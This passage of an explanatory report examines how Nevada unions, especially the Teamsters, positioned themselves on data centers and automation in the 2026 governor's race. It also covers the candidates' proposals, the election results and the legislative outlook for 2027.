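The Nevada Teamsters began internal talks in April 2026 to find a common position before the November election. Kinson called the subject "a political minefield". The union interviewed more than 180 candidates from both parties, he told Reuters. It was unlikely to support candidates who opposed strong worker protections or wanted to ban new data centers outright.

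This approach let the union avoid choosing between its members. It ruled out the policy most harmful to construction workers but left candidates free to support environmental rules, higher taxes or a pause on tax breaks. The demand for "strong" worker protections was meant to help members in casinos and transportation, but the published account does not define "strong". A candidate could have met the demand by supporting a law on severance pay, or perhaps just by promising to support collective bargaining.

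The talks led the Nevada Teamsters to endorse the Democratic attorney general, according to Reuters. The endorsement almost certainly went to Aaron Ford, who held that office and was running for governor. No Teamsters announcement naming him has surfaced, but he had close contact with the union. At the start of September, his campaign publicized a town hall he had held at Teamsters Local 14 on data centers and rising electricity costs.

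The Teamsters' full list of endorsements for November is unclear. For the June primaries, Teamsters Joint Council 42's *California & Nevada Teamsters Endorsements* (2026) gave only general criteria: a commitment to working families, union rights and the labor movement. The Nevada State AFL-CIO mostly endorsed Democrats in the primaries, including James Ohrenschall, who sponsored Senate Bill 395, the Teamsters' bill on driverless trucks. But it also endorsed Lisa Krasner, a Republican state senator from northern Nevada.

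Unions disagreed more openly about the governor's race:

| Organization | Candidate | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| IBEW Local 401, electricians in Reno | Ford | December 2025 |
| Western States Regional Council of Carpenters | Lombardo | March 2026 |
| Nevada State AFL-CIO | Ford | May 2026 |
| Culinary Union | Ford | May 2026 |
| Clark County Education Association | Lombardo | Date unclear |
| Nevada Teamsters | Ford, almost certainly | By late October 2026 |

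The Carpenters endorsed Joe Lombardo after supporting the Democratic governor Steve Sisolak in 2022, according to the Lombardo campaign's *Western States Regional Council of Carpenters Endorses Governor Joe Lombardo for Re-Election* (2026). The announcement referred broadly to economic growth and good jobs, so the endorsement does not necessarily show support for data centers. Other construction unions backed Aaron Ford. His campaign's *AFSCME Local 4041 Endorses Aaron Ford for Governor* listed the Operating Engineers' Local 3, the Laborers' Local 169 and a second electricians' local among his supporters.

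The timing also makes these endorsements weak evidence of what the unions thought about data center policy. Local 401 backed Ford more than eight months before he proposed to pause the industry's tax breaks. In his campaign's *IBEW Local 401 Endorses Aaron Ford for Governor* (2025), Ford promised to work with unions for better wages, health care and retirement. Electricians could support that platform even if they later disliked his position on data centers.

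Unions had other reasons to reward or punish politicians in 2026. Some were angry with lawmakers over a failed bill on film production tax credits, and that anger influenced their primary endorsements, The Nevada Independent reported. The Culinary Union also supported the bill but did not necessarily make it a test for candidates.

### What Ford and Lombardo proposed

Aaron Ford announced on August 19 that he would pause new tax breaks for data centers. He proposed further restrictions that month and later promised a bill to expand the state's utilities commission and protect customers from higher electricity prices, according to his campaign. He did not propose a ban, so his position was compatible with the one the Teamsters had adopted.

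*Why Nevada candidates can't stop talking about data centers* (Racker, Neugeboren and colleagues, 2026) reported that Lombardo supported data center development and proposed directing tax money from the industry to schools and colleges. His campaign pointed out that Ford, as a state senator, had sponsored the 2015 bill that created the tax breaks. Ford replied that data centers had changed dramatically since then. That is a fair defense of the original bill, since AI has greatly increased the size of these projects, but Ford was still campaigning against a program he had helped create.

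A pause on new tax breaks could reduce the number of later projects, which matters to apprentices like Williams who have decades of work ahead. It would not necessarily stop construction, because projects that already have the tax breaks could continue and Nevada would still offer cheap land and no corporate income tax.

The candidates differed more on labor law. Ford promised to repeal Nevada's "right-to-work" law, which lets workers covered by a union contract refuse to pay the union. Meyerson (2026), in *Can Nevada Democrats Roll a Trifecta?*, knew of no other 2026 platform with that promise. Lombardo had vetoed several bills from the Democratic legislature, including one on paid family leave. Ford also wanted developers to work with registered apprenticeship programs, according to his campaign's *AFL-CIO Endorses Aaron Ford for Governor*.

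None of these proposals would directly restrict a casino's use of kiosks or chatbots. Repealing right-to-work could give Local 986 more dues and more bargaining power, but the union would still have to win automation clauses from each employer. Apprenticeships could help people enter the building trades, though few displaced valets and clerks are likely to choose one late in their careers.

Groups spent more than $970,000 in a month on political ads that mentioned data centers, over an eighth of all political ad spending in Nevada. The issue suited attack ads because the public disliked the projects. Racker and colleagues cited an Emerson College poll in which nearly 59% of Nevadans opposed data centers in or near their communities.

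### The results on November 3

News organizations called the governor's race for Ford early on November 4. He will be Nevada's first Black governor. Democrats also flipped several Assembly seats and kept control of both houses of the legislature. They won all six statewide offices, which they last held together in 1962, according to Mueller, Reynolds and Aldrete (2026), in *One night, different vibes*.

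Those reporters attributed much of Ford's victory to anger at President Donald Trump and the Republican Party. Brendan McGhee, a 62-year-old voter at a Democratic election party, mentioned Medicare cuts and the cost of living. CBS News' *Democrat Aaron Ford wins 2026 Nevada governor's race* (2026) cited tariffs and the decline in tourism. These explanations fit a swing that reached races across the country better than AI does.

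Data centers may still have added to Ford's support. Federal plans for a very large one had alarmed residents of Boulder City, and in October *Could data centers help swing Nevada's governor race?* (Ramirez, 2026) reported that some thought the issue could help Democrats win back the governor's office. A reasonable test would be to compare Boulder City's results with those of similar towns that had no such project. If Ford gained several more points in Boulder City than in those towns, local opposition to the data center probably helped him.

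The statewide results give little support to the idea that data centers were a decisive problem for Lombardo in particular. Ford's campaign had nicknamed him "Data Center Joe", but he received significantly more votes than the other Republicans running statewide, and one would expect a decisive problem to have left him with fewer. Data centers could still have lost him some votes, since he had advantages that could have offset the loss: he was the incumbent, and Republicans spent nearly $2.50 on ads in the governor's race for every dollar Democrats spent.

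Voters may also oppose data centers for reasons other than automation. A homeowner in Boulder City who worries about water and a valet on the Strip who worries about robotaxis might both choose Ford. To measure AI's effect on the vote, researchers would need to survey voters about job losses and data centers separately, and compare people who supported the same party in 2024. No such survey of Nevada voters is known.

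The Teamsters' endorsement did not settle every member's vote either. When Ford took questions from a group of Las Vegas Teamsters that autumn, Meyerson saw signs that they had been affected by Lombardo's attacks, which portrayed Ford as self-interested and too close to California's Democrats. No count shows how the union's members voted.

### What the winners plan to do

Ford has made no known new commitment on AI and jobs since the election. His promise to pause tax breaks may be one of the easier ones to keep. Until 2025, the state board that grants the breaks had to approve any company that pledged to meet the requirements, according to Racker and colleagues. The board has more room to refuse now that the rule has ended.

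State Senator Dina Neal, a Democrat from North Las Vegas, plans a stronger bill for the 2027 session that would repeal the tax breaks and place a moratorium on building data centers. That would put the Teamsters in a difficult position, because they objected to an outright ban and a moratorium can be temporary. They could support a short pause to study water and electricity use, but the building trades would probably resist any pause long enough to leave their members without work.

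Union bills should have a better chance than they did under Lombardo. But Democrats controlled the Assembly when Senate Bill 395 died there, so the Teamsters will still have to persuade lawmakers in the party they mostly support.
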